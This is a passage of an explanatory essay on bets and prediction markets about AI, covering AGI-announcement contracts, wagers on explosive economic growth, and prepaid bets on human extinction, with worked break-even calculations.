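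The same essay discusses a contract on Venezuela's presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, but the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, so "official information" indicated that he had won and a "consensus of credible reporting" arguably indicated that he had lost. Polymarket's AGI rule contains both phrases. Before the briefing, ClearMarket, which grades how clearly contracts define their outcomes, noted on its page that the rule had several sources and no way to break a tie between them. Orrery rated the risk of a disputed resolution as low.

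### How two exchanges can disagree about nearly the same event

Unclear wording affects the price long before anyone makes a statement. Suppose traders give a 3% chance to a formal declaration by OpenAI in 2026 and a 25% chance to a borderline remark like Brockman's. If they think Polymarket has a 40% chance of accepting such a remark, Yes on Polymarket is worth 3 + 0.4 × 25, or 13 cents. If they think Kalshi has an 8% chance, Yes there is worth 3 + 0.08 × 25, or 5 cents. The 8-cent gap comes entirely from how they expect each exchange to rule, since their opinion of OpenAI is the same in both cases.

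Trading on a gap like this is risky because the two exchanges may rule differently. A trader could buy Yes on Kalshi for 5 cents and No on Polymarket for 87 cents. If the exchanges rule the same way, one of her shares pays $1 and she makes 8 cents. But if Polymarket accepts a remark that Kalshi rejects, both shares are worthless and she loses the 92 cents she spent. She breaks even on average if the chance of this is 8%, as it is in the example (a 25% chance of a borderline remark multiplied by the 32-point difference in how likely the exchanges are to accept it).

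The trade is worthwhile only if she thinks the exchanges are less likely than that to disagree. Even then, fees, forgone interest and the effort of keeping money on two exchanges reduce her gain. She can also buy only a few hundred dollars' worth of a thinly traded contract before her own purchases move the price. A gap of several cents could therefore last for months. In April 2026 there was hardly any gap, as Yes cost 15 cents on Kalshi early in the month and 16 cents on Polymarket near the end.

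Anyone using the price to judge how likely OpenAI is to announce AGI therefore has to estimate how much of it comes from borderline remarks. In the example, such remarks account for 10 of the 13 cents on Polymarket and 2 of the 5 cents on Kalshi.

### Trading by insiders

Employees of OpenAI may know what the company plans to say about a model weeks before a briefing. Kalshi's rules for its contract on an AGI announcement by any company bar anyone who holds material information that is not public. They also bar employees of the sources that Kalshi uses to verify the outcome. Those sources include the company making the announcement, so on a literal reading none of its employees may trade, whatever they know. The Information reported that the AI companies were also trying to stop staff from betting on confidential information.

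Astral Codex Ten argued that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who only want to read the price, because insiders move it towards the truth. This holds for a contract on the date of a model's release, where an engineer might know that the launch has slipped. Such contracts also attract more money. The Information reported that bets on one OpenAI model totaled nearly $10 million in a single week.

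The argument is less convincing when the event is an announcement, because the people with the best information can also decide what happens. An executive who owned Yes shares could make them pay out by wording a statement more strongly. The price might then be accurate, but only because someone had changed the outcome to fit a bet. In June 2026 about $9,100 was available to trade against, so nobody in Brockman's position had much to gain from this. The problem would be more serious if the contracts grew large enough for their prices to be worth consulting.

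Even a few insiders can discourage other traders. A trader who offers to sell Yes at 13 cents has to consider that the buyer may have seen a draft of the press release. She can protect herself by asking for 20 cents or by not trading, and either choice leaves the market thinner. Inside knowledge of a model's abilities matters less here than in a contract on AGI itself, because an engineer who thinks the model falls far short of AGI could still lose money on No if the company announces AGI anyway.

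### Metaculus and questions about capability

Outside evaluators were more cautious than Brockman. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with software designed for it, but 62.7% with the neutral software that the benchmark's organisers use to compare models. The organisers also said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the puzzles, unlike the real world, are closed and predictable. The exchange contracts would pay on an announcement whether or not it was justified.

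Metaculus takes the other approach. Its members stake no money, and its main questions about AGI describe what a machine must be able to do. The question on the first general AI system asks for a single system that can:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio;
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, when it has suitable robotic hardware;
- score at least 75% on every task in MMLU and 90% on average;
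- solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS at the first attempt.

An easier question, on "weakly general" AI, combines a less demanding Turing test with a language puzzle, a school mathematics exam and a video game.

Brockman's remarks cannot settle either question, but the criteria share the problems of the private bets. Barnett and Besiroglu's list also included MMLU and APPS, which Barnett came to consider weak tests. The model car requirement resembles their dishwashing robot, so a late forecast on this question may reflect doubts about robots' dexterity rather than about machine intelligence.

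Metaculus forecasters have no money locked up, so they can report a 2% probability for a distant event without giving up any interest. They also have less to gain by correcting other people's mistakes, because they earn only points and reputation, while a trader who sees a bad price on an exchange can, at least in principle, profit from it.

Forecasts of AGI can differ greatly from the prices of contracts on its announcement. The Information reported in late 2025 that Manifold's users thought AGI was about equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. In June 2026, Kalshi's traders paid 71 cents for a contract that some company would announce AGI before 2030. If both figures are roughly right, the chance of AGI before 2030 is below 50%, and at least 21 of the 71 cents must come from cases in which a company announces AGI before Manifold's users would agree that it exists. The comparison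 is rough because the figures come from different people about half a year apart, and many of Manifold's users may have since come to expect AGI sooner.

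## Bets on economic growth: Caplan and Karnofsky, Moll and MacAskill

Some bettors use economic output rather than a company's announcement to settle their bets. They use gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces in a year, or gross world product, the same total for the whole world. "Real" figures leave out the effect of inflation. A bet on output needs no definition of AGI, and statisticians already publish the numbers.

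### Feast or famine by 2044

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks AI will be like electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically, but is undecided whether the change will be good or bad. Caplan gives the terms of their bet in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, real gross world product is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000.

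Karnofsky stakes $1,000 to win $5,000, so he breaks even if the combined probability of the boom and the collapse is 1,000/6,000, or one in six. He could give each of them 10% and still expect a profit, although neither would justify the bet alone. He also wins if something other than AI causes the boom or the collapse. One of Caplan's readers put Karnofsky's chances of winning at about 10% and attributed much of that to the risk of war.

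To quadruple in 20 years, the world economy would have to grow by an average of 4^(1/20) − 1, or about 7.2%, a year. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, points out that an economy growing at 7% doubles every decade. At 3% a year, roughly the recent pace, world output in 2044 would be only 1.8 times its 2024 level. But growth need not be steady. Karnofsky would also win if output grew by 3% a year until 2039 and then by 21% a year for five years, so he can like the bet even if he expects very little to happen for 15 years.

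For output to halve, it would have to shrink by 3.4% a year for 20 years or fall suddenly. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, discusses the writer Martin Ford's argument that automation could shrink an economy because the workers who lose their wages are also the customers. Only an extreme case of this would halve world output, since the owners of the machines would also have to leave most of their new income unspent. A war or a pandemic is a more obvious cause, but the stakes are void if either man dies or becomes incapacitated before the bet is settled. If each had a 70% chance of living through such a disaster, independently of the other, Karnofsky could collect in only about half of such cases.

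#### Uncounted production, and Caplan as judge

World output has to pass the threshold "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Karnofsky was thinking of AI systems that pursue their own goals and produce huge amounts of material, perhaps in outer space, without selling any of it to people. Official statistics might leave this out, so Karnofsky could lose even if actual output had passed the threshold. Caplan has promised to count such production.

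It is not clear how he would do so. GDP adds up different goods using their prices, and a factory that nobody buys or uses has no price. A commenter on the post suggested that if the world grew 1,000 times as many zucchini but wanted only 50 times as many, the excess should not count. That rule is sensible for zucchini, but it would also exclude the factories in space.

Caplan will decide who has won, although he is one of the bettors. The standard favours Karnofsky, who wins if Caplan thinks it is even "plausible" that output reached one of the thresholds. One reader joked that AI would take the economy to 3.99 times its old size, alluding to Caplan's 2008 bet that no European Union country with over 10 million people would leave before 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016 but did not formally leave until 31 January 2020, so Caplan won, and his readers still argue about it. He would have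 more trouble winning on a technicality this time, because statisticians can't measure world output to within a quarter of a percent. If they reported 3.99, it would be plausible that the true figure was 4.

If Caplan dies, backup judges will name a winner, though no money will change hands. Karnofsky trusts Caplan to rule fairly because Caplan bets in public and would damage his reputation by ruling unfairly to save $5,000.

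### The bet of August 2026

Deciding the winner of a larger bet requires almost no judgment. Benjamin Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics, proposed it on X on 14 August 2026, and the parties agreed the terms over the next two days. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Moll 2026) sets out those terms. The believers in explosive growth win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American real GDP per person is at least 15% above its highest level up to a year earlier. The wager consists of three separate bets, all at 4:1.

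| Betting on fast growth | Stake | Betting against it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill, philosopher | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie, AI researcher | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | | $240,000 |

The believers can't win through a rebound from a recession, because output per person is compared with its previous peak. Suppose it falls from 100 to 85 and returns to 100 a year later. It has risen by 17.6% in a year, but it is no higher than before the recession, so the believers don't win.

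Under another clause, the bettors will divide output by the number of human beings, even if official statistics count AI systems as part of the population. This protects the believers, because counting AI systems could make output per "person" collapse during the boom they had predicted.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis revises its estimate of each quarter's GDP as more data arrive. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will use the bureau's third estimate for that quarter, so that a preliminary figure doesn't decide a close result. Outside that range, the bet settles as soon as any release shows a qualifying quarter, and later revisions don't reopen it. This gives the believers a slight advantage, because a large upward revision to an old quarter could still win them the bet, but a downward revision couldn't reverse a win. If the bureau abandons the series or the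 result is ambiguous, a neutral arbiter will decide.

The bettors also fixed the stakes in August 2026 dollars. If consumer prices double before Moll loses, he owes $80,000. Without this rule, inflation could make the loser's debt almost worthless.

None of the bettors has deposited money with a third party until the result is known, so they can keep it invested for up to seven years and avoid the cost that deters exchange traders from long contracts. But each winner has to trust the loser to pay, whereas Kurzweil and Kapor paid at the start. The risk is greatest for Albanie and Cohen, because Ho would owe them $200,000 at the same time. If Cohen thought there was a 10% chance that Ho would not pay, Cohen's break-even probability would rise from 20% to 21.7%.

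#### What the 20% means

The terms give the "implied probability" of fast growth as 20%, which is $60,000 divided by the $300,000 at stake, but none of the five bettors has to believe that figure. If a dollar is worth the same to them whether or not fast growth happens, MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen each put the probability at 20% or more, and Moll and Ho each put it at 20% or less.

Moll's own estimate is probably much lower. According to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, an essay he published in September with the economist Alex Imas concludes that double-digit growth in rich countries is "extremely unlikely over the next 10-15 years". If Moll's estimate is 2%, his expected gain is 0.98 × $10,000 − 0.02 × $40,000, or $9,000, and he could have offered much longer odds. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) favors Moll's side but describes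 both sides as sincere.

### If a dollar is worth less after an explosion

The believers win their money only if the country has become much richer, when they may have less use for it. Let *k* be the value of a dollar in the fast-growth outcome divided by its value in the other outcome. At 4:1, the general formula for the threshold becomes

p > 1/(1 + 4k).

| Value of a dollar if growth explodes, compared with its value if it doesn't | Break-even probability |
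|---|---|
| Twice as much | 11% |
| The same | 20% |
| Three quarters | 25% |
| Half | 33% |
| One fifth | 56% |
| One tenth | 71% |

If fast growth would make a dollar worth only a fifth as much to the bettors, Albanie and Cohen need a credence above 56% in fast growth to expect to benefit from the bet. Ho could accept it even if he thought fast growth had a 50% chance, because losing $200,000 with fast growth would hurt him only as much as losing $40,000 without it. Adjusting the stakes for inflation doesn't help, since $100,000 will buy the same goods as before but the winner may already be able to afford them.

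A fifth is probably too low for most people. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's spending, so that it halves when spending doubles. On that assumption, a dollar would be worth a fifth as much only if the winner's spending were five times as high. One year of 15% growth would not raise spending that much, and the bet pays out as soon as the first such year is on record. In the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), produced for the Anthropic Institute, American GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI. For someone whose spending was also 32% higher, a dollar would be worth about three quarters as much, and the threshold would be 25%.

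But people also take future growth into account. An economy growing by 15% a year would be five times as large in under 12 years, and a winner who expected this could start spending her savings at once. A threshold near 56% therefore makes sense for someone who expects a long period of explosive growth, and one near 25% for someone who expects a one-time jump.

The effect would be reversed for some bettors. In the same scenario, nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Wages in "cognitive" occupations, which include management, the professions and office work, are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI. After the explosion, a dollar would be worth more to a bettor who lived on such a salary and owned no shares, and her threshold would be about 18%.

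Caplan had tried to deal with the problem in an earlier wager with Matthew Barnett, who also made the benchmark bets with Besiroglu. They bet on whether gross world product would rise more than 30% above its previous peak in a single year before 2043. Caplan explains in *Explosive Growth Bet* that $2,000 would be trivial if Barnett were right. They therefore set the stakes in shares of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If Barnett loses, he pays whatever $500 of the index bought in July 2023 is then worth. If Caplan loses, he pays the value of $2,000 of the index bought at the same time. If explosive growth made the shares worth five times what they would otherwise be, and a dollar a fifth as valuable, the two effects would cancel and the threshold would return to 20%. This works only if the companies in the index benefit from the boom. Private AI companies might keep most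 of the profit, or governments might tax it away.

Karnofsky has some protection because his bet also pays in a collapse, when a dollar may be worth more. Suppose he thinks a boom has a 15% chance and a collapse that both men survive has a 5% chance. Suppose also that a dollar would be worth a fifth as much as today after the boom and three times as much after the collapse. In today's dollars, his expected winnings are $5,000 × (0.15 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 3), or $900, and his expected loss is $800. Five sixths of the $900 comes from the collapse, although he thinks it is a third as likely as the boom.

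#### MacAskill's charity clause

If MacAskill wins, Moll will send $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or other risks to humanity's survival, rather than paying MacAskill. The terms list several examples, including METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which does AI safety research. It is unclear from the terms whether Moll or MacAskill picks the charity.

This removes the effect of MacAskill's own wealth. The bet's value now depends on how much good a donation could do once explosive growth had begun, compared with what MacAskill would have done with the $10,000 he loses if it doesn't begin. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues that the best opportunities to influence the outcome will have passed by then, because people will be dead or will have lost control, or else things will be going well and charities will have plenty of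 money. If a donation would do a fifth as much good, MacAskill's threshold is 56%, the same as for a bettor who takes cash and grows rich.

The title of that discussion refers to MacAskill's opposing view that donors should save money for an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. He presumably thinks that late donations can still do a lot of good. If a dollar for AI safety would be worth twice as much to him in the fast-growth world, his threshold is only 11%. Because of the charity clause, his threshold depends on the disputed question of when donations are most useful rather than on his personal finances, and this could move it in either direction. The clause changes nothing for Moll, who loses $40,000 of his own money if growth explodes.

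### Whether output could rise 15% in a year

American output per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth ranging from 0.1% to 30%. Moll and Imas begin with some of the high forecasts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested 10% to 15% a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, has advised people to prepare for years in which the economy doubles.

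In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones thinks that growth could well speed up but that "weak links" will slow the acceleration. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive, because people still do the parts of the work that computers can't. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes Jones's argument as a strong reason to expect only modest effects for a decade or two.

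Suppose the economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, AI does a share *s* of them at practically no cost, and the workers it frees move at once to the remaining tasks. Output then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). If AI takes over a fifth of the work, output rises by only 25%, however good the AI becomes at those tasks. To raise output by 15% within one year, AI would have to take over about 13% of the remaining work in that year.

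The outcome of the bet therefore depends largely on how quickly AI raises output. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) argues that even if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, total output would rise by only 20%, because those sectors make up about a fifth of the economy. Childcare, care for the elderly, construction and hospitality would gain little. But MacAskill would win if the 20% rise came in a single year. Moll would need gains of that size to be spread over several years, as they were with earlier technologies.

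Caplan expects delay mostly for political reasons. He asks how the world economy could explode when it can take a decade to get building permits, and he thinks no AI could be persuasive enough to change the regulators' minds. This argument applies much better to factories and power stations than to software, which people can copy without a permit. He also describes his opponent as predicting that output will more than double in a year, although the bet requires only 30% growth.

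#### The case for fast growth

Believers reply that weak links are tasks that machines can't do, and that sufficiently advanced AI and robots would leave very few such tasks. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, observes that a leading study of weak links, by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, uses a model that would have been familiar to economists ten years ago. The study measures how much automation contributed to past growth, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks AI will be a different kind of automation.

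Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give a reason to expect more than a one-off gain. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines can produce about twice as much. But a larger workforce also has more ideas, which raise everyone's productivity, so output can more than double. Human populations grow too slowly for this to cause explosive growth, but companies could add AI workers as fast as they could build computers, and some of the extra output would pay for more computers. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none ruled out growth ten times as fast as today's. In the model in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks.

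MacAskill's expectations go further. In a February 2025 podcast with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he said he had changed his mind about AI timelines and discussed how people might cope with a century of progress in a decade. A century of growth at 2% multiplies output by about seven. Fitting that into ten years would require growth of about 22% a year, easily enough to win the bet. But MacAskill was speaking of progress in general, and scientific discoveries might take years to turn into goods that people buy. The faster growth would also have to begin early enough to produce a qualifying year before the end of 2033.

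In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, AI affects 30% of all tasks by the start of 2030, which is about half of today's cognitive work. It more than doubles productivity on those tasks, does 90% of them without a person, and creates no new tasks for people. GDP then grows by 15.4% a year in log terms, which is 16.6% in ordinary terms, or about 16% per person, so MacAskill's side would narrowly win. New ideas contribute almost nothing to this growth by 2030, and the model leaves out progress in robotics.

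The result depends heavily on how easily the economy can add capital such as data centres. Korinek and colleagues base their assumption about this on a study that Moll co-wrote. If capital is much harder to add, GDP in 2030 is 21% above the path without AI, compared with 32% in the main version. Scaling the growth rate down in proportion gives about 11%, short of the 15% needed, although growth could still pass that level before the deadline.

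Korinek and colleagues don't give the probability of any of their scenarios, which someone betting at 4:1 would need to know. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, mentioned the extreme scenario at the IMF and World Bank meetings in October, and Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* stressed that its GDP figure was not a prediction. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, similarly objects that the researcher Damon Binder's work on an "industrial explosion" shows that one is possible but very little about whether it is likely.

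Surveys favour Moll. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in each of five groups, among them economists and employees of AI companies, expected growth of 2.5% a year. A median shows little about unlikely outcomes, since a person who expects 2.5% could still give a 20% chance to growth of 15%. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it, then ran the answers of those who completed every question through their model. The median result was 5.3% growth in 2030, and three quarters of the results were no higher than about 10%. People who have thought hard about the question still disagree. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk about explosive growth, Besiroglu put the probability of such growth at 65%, and his opponent put it at 10% to 20%.

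### Betting on a crash

The Korea Times article also predicts that the AI boom will end in a market crash. Two contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, Remmelt Ellen and Marcus Abramovitch, have bet on whether one will happen by the end of 2026, with Ellen expecting a crash. They defined a crash using fixed levels of revenue at AI companies. Revenues have since risen so far above those levels that the industry could lose a large part of its income, and investors most of their money, without meeting the definition.

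A threshold set as a percentage below the highest revenue so far would have risen with the market, just as Moll's threshold rises with each new peak in GDP. If Ellen loses, that will be good evidence that revenues did not collapse to their old levels, but weak evidence about whether investors overpaid for AI companies. The two bets also don't conflict, because someone could reasonably expect both a crash in 2026 and explosive growth by 2033. Companies kept building the internet after technology shares crashed in 2000.

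### Would GDP register superintelligence?

Statisticians calculate real growth by multiplying the growth in each good by its share of spending and adding up the results. As AI makes something more abundant, its further growth may therefore count for less, because its share of spending can fall. If AI services make up 10% of spending and their quantity doubles in a year, they add ten percentage points to growth. But if they become so cheap that people spend only 2% of their money on them, another doubling adds two points.

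New goods cause a different problem. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell explains that a new good can make everyone better off without raising measured growth, because the formula counts only how fast its quantity grows once it exists. If AI invents a cure for dementia that soon accounts for a tenth of all spending and then sells in the same quantity every year, the cure adds nothing further to growth. When everything else grows by 2%, the total grows by 1.8%, so the cure has slightly lowered the growth rate. Trammell thinks that self-copying, general-purpose robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without one in GDP, or the reverse.

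GDP can also rise before AI has done anything useful. IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) notes that the statistics count spending on data centres at once but can miss AI's wider effects on productivity. That spending is very unlikely to decide Moll's bet. The Korea Times puts the whole AI build-out at $2.4 trillion, or about 8% of a year's American output, so even if companies spent all of it in the United States in a single year, growth would probably stay below 15%. A win for MacAskill would therefore be strong evidence of an extraordinary change in the economy. His losing would be much weaker evidence against an extraordinary advance in AI, because a superintelligence might exist only in a laboratory, be held up by permits, or produce mostly things that GDP undercounts.

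The bettors have handled this weakness differently. Moll and MacAskill use the official series, accepting that it may miss something, so that the result will be hard to dispute. Karnofsky relies on Caplan to correct the statistics. Barnett also has a bet with Ted Sanders, on nearly the same terms as his bet with Caplan, which Barnett wins if either world output or world energy consumption rises more than 30% above its previous peak in a year. The energy condition could capture growth that output statistics miss, because an economy of machines would need a great deal of power even if nobody could price what it made.

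No winner could collect if superintelligence killed everyone, so the probability that MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen give to that outcome adds nothing to what they can expect to win. This is why Caplan pays first in his bets on human extinction.

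## Bets on human extinction in which the doubter pays first

Nobody could collect on an ordinary bet after human extinction, so people who expect it use prepaid bets. The doubter pays at the start, and the believer pays back a larger sum if humanity is still alive on an agreed date. If the believer is right, she has extra money to spend before extinction.

### "The Apocalypse Bet"

Yudkowsky proposed such a contract in a 2007 blog post, "The Apocalypse Bet". In his example, one person thinks gold will become worthless in 2020 and another thinks it will happen in 2030. The second person pays the first an ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020, and the first pays back two ounces a year from 2020 to 2030. If gold becomes worthless in 2020, the first person has received ten ounces and repays nothing of value. If it keeps its value until 2030, the second person has paid ten ounces and received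 twenty.

Yudkowsky imagined a market of such contracts, in which people who expected a later apocalypse paid people who expected an earlier one. The trades would not show whether people expected a hostile superintelligence, an engineered plague, or a friendly superintelligence that made gold pointless. He suggested asking the traders why they had bet.

The economist Robin Hanson replied that such contracts would only reproduce interest rates. Paying back two ounces for one after ten years amounts to a loan at 7.2% a year. A borrower might accept that rate because he expects never to repay, or because he is short of gold now and expects to have plenty later. An interest rate combines how much people want things sooner with how likely they think they are to have to repay, and Hanson thought it very hard to separate the two. A bigger market wouldn't help, because if believers offered to pay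 15% while everyone else paid 5%, people with no opinion about the apocalypse would borrow at 5% and lend to the believers until the gap closed.

Yudkowsky asked whether traders who were thinking about superintelligence might settle on a different rate. Hanson answered that nobody could make them consider only that and ignore everything else that might affect the price. Another reader pointed out that an old man who didn't care about his heirs would take the early payments because he expected to die before he had to repay them. Yudkowsky wanted the debt to pass to the bettor's estate, which would answer this objection but not Hanson's. He later added a note to the post conceding that Hanson had shown why the idea wouldn't work.

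### Three prepaid bets

Ten years after the post, Yudkowsky made a prepaid bet anyway. In January 2017 Caplan sent him $100, and Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned AI" has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Nonaligned AI means AI that pursues its own goals outside human control.

Yudkowsky wrote the terms, which mostly define what counts as the end of the world. Caplan wins if biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth. He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI they control, but not if somebody builds an AI and turns it loose. The distinction has no effect on the money, because Caplan couldn't collect in either case. Caplan said he would happily have bet at the same odds on the end of the world from any cause. If Yudkowsky dies first, his main heir takes on the debt, provided the heir inherited more than $200.

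The second bet was a hundred times as large. Vasco Grilo had given most of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but came to think that farmed animals were a better cause. He looked for someone worried enough about AI to take a bet that would raise money for the animals. He chose Greg Colbourn, an investor who thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to bring doom (Grilo 2024, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*). Grilo put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. He paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of his choice in January 2028.

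Colbourn then bet against Caplan too. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that he had paid Colbourn $250 on the same terms as in 2017. Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030.

### What credence the terms require

All three believers' payments double, but over very different periods. Suppose the believer receives *X* now and owes 2*X* after *T* years if humanity survives. Let *r* be the yearly interest rate above inflation, and *p* her credence that humanity will be extinct by the deadline. A payment of 2*X* in *T* years costs 2*X*/(1 + r)^T in today's money, and she expects to make it with probability 1 − p. She therefore gains on average if

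X > (1 − p)·2X/(1 + r)^T,

which means that

p > 1 − (1 + r)^T/2.

The table gives this break-even probability for each bet at several interest rates. The 2026 column assumes that Caplan paid about three and a half years before the deadline.

| Interest above inflation | Yudkowsky, 2017 (13 years) | Colbourn, 2024 (3.67 years) | Colbourn, 2026 (3.5 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
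| 2% | 35% | 46% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% | 41% |
| 10% | any credence | 29% | 30% |
| 15% | any credence | 16% | 18% |
| 20% | any credence | 2% | 5% |

Grilo puts the average yearly return on global shares since 1900 at 5%. At that rate, Yudkowsky needed to put the chance of extinction at only about 6% to gain from his bet, while Colbourn needed about 40%. At 5.5%, $100 doubles in 13 years, so Yudkowsky could have accepted the bet even if he had been certain that humanity would survive. For this reason, Caplan said he was mainly betting that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. He thought rates that high were highly unlikely, but still vastly more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

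The interest rate matters much less over a short period. Raising it from 0% to 5% lowers the threshold for the 2017 bet from 50% to 6%, but lowers the threshold for the 2024 bet only from 50% to 40%. A prepaid bet with a near deadline is therefore much easier to interpret. It is also a worse deal for the believer, as Caplan pointed out when he compared his two bets. He argued that believers should instead see it as a better deal, since AI has advanced faster than most people expected and his defeat should look more foreseeable than in 2017. But accepting would be justified only if their credence in extinction by 2030 had risen above 40%.

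The same fractions are very loose upper bounds on the doubters' probabilities of extinction. Grilo calculated that he needed to receive at least 60% of the repayment on average, so at 5% he could have accepted the bet even if he had put the probability of extinction at just under 40%, about a million times his actual estimate.

The formula also assumes that a dollar after the deadline is worth as much to the believer as a dollar today. Someone who expects AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich would expect to repay the money easily if she survived. If a euro would be worth half as much to her in 2028 as in 2024, repaying €20,000 in 2028 would be no worse for her than paying €10,000 in 2024, and she should accept Grilo's terms whatever probability she gives to extinction.

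A commenter under Caplan's announcement described an older bet that separates the danger of superintelligence from its date. The commenter paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates a nonaligned superintelligence and the world survives it, but nothing if nobody ever creates one. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should expect to gain if he puts the chance of that payout below 1%. If he had to pay after 20 years and money earned 5% a year in the meantime, the threshold would be about 2.7%. A $10 bet is weak evidence of either man's probabilities, but its terms are closer to what Yudkowsky argues than those of the 2017 bet, which he could lose simply because superintelligence arrived in 2031.

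### Borrowing from a bank

The economist Scott Sumner thought the bet was just a loan, apart from putting two well-known people on record. In a comment on Caplan's announcement, he asked whether he would still owe his mortgage if the world ended, making the point that nobody would repay a bank after human extinction either.

If the believer can borrow from a bank at a real rate *b*, she expects to repay (1 − p)·X·(1 + b)^T. On the doubling bet she expects to repay (1 − p)·2X. Her credence enters both expressions only through the factor (1 − p), so it doesn't affect which is cheaper. The bet is the better deal only if the bank would charge her more than 5.5% above inflation for the 2017 bet, or about 21% for the 2024 one. A person who is 99% sure of extinction by the end of 2027 and can borrow at 10% would do better to take the bank loan than Grilo's bet. This is Hanson's objection applied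 to two people. Her refusal wouldn't show that she lacks the belief, and if she accepted, it might only be because her credit is too poor to get a better rate.

Comparing the bet with a bank loan can be misleading if inflation is ignored. One reader calculated that borrowing $100 at 6% for 13 years would cost Yudkowsky $213, slightly more than the $200 he would owe Caplan. But the $200 rises with consumer prices, while the bank debt does not. At 2.5% annual inflation, he would owe Caplan $276 by 2030, so the bank loan would be cheaper.

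Zach Stein-Perlman raised the same objection under Grilo's post. He said Colbourn could do strictly better by borrowing the money, giving it to PauseAI and repaying about 1.5 times as much in four years. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him, whatever he owned, because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15%, and he could lose his collateral if the market fell.

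Those are real disadvantages, but they don't fully answer the objection. At 10% a year, a debt of €10,000 grows to about €14,200 over the period of the bet, and at 15% to about €16,700, whereas Colbourn owes Grilo €20,000 plus inflation. Grilo's better reply was that cheaper loans are no reason to refuse a bet that is itself worth taking. A believer should borrow from the bank until the next loan would be as expensive as the bet, and then both borrow and bet. But this makes the bet a last resort, and Colbourn had other borrowing available.

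### Money set aside for the repayment

Commenters under Grilo's post also discussed an objection Yudkowsky had made to Colbourn's offers. If the believer locks up the money she may have to repay, she can't spend it before the deadline, so she gains nothing from being paid early.

Suppose a believer has €100,000 and plans to spend half of it before the deadline and keep half in case humanity survives. She accepts €10,000, spends that as well, and sets aside €20,000 of her reserve for the repayment. By the deadline she has spent €60,000, and if humanity survives she has €30,000 left after repaying. If she had refused the bet and taken the extra €10,000 from her reserve, she would also have spent €60,000, but she would have €40,000 left because she would owe no interest on her own money.

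The bet makes sense for the believer only if she can't access her savings or expects them to grow very fast. Colbourn said both applied to him to some extent. He owned a house that he rented out, and he expected his cryptocurrency and start-up shares to more than double if humanity survived. Stein-Perlman replied that a person who relies on such returns is betting on her investments, not on doom. He was right about fast growth, since an investor who expects to double her money in under four years should borrow at Grilo's rate whatever she believes about AI.

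Defenders of prepaid bets have suggested two further ways the believer could benefit. A larger bank balance gives some protection against emergencies even if the believer never spends it, but this benefit is small. The believer could also spend the whole payment before the deadline and repay the debt out of later earnings, perhaps with a year's grace. That requires a steady income, and people with a steady income can usually get a bank loan.

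### A believer who can't repay

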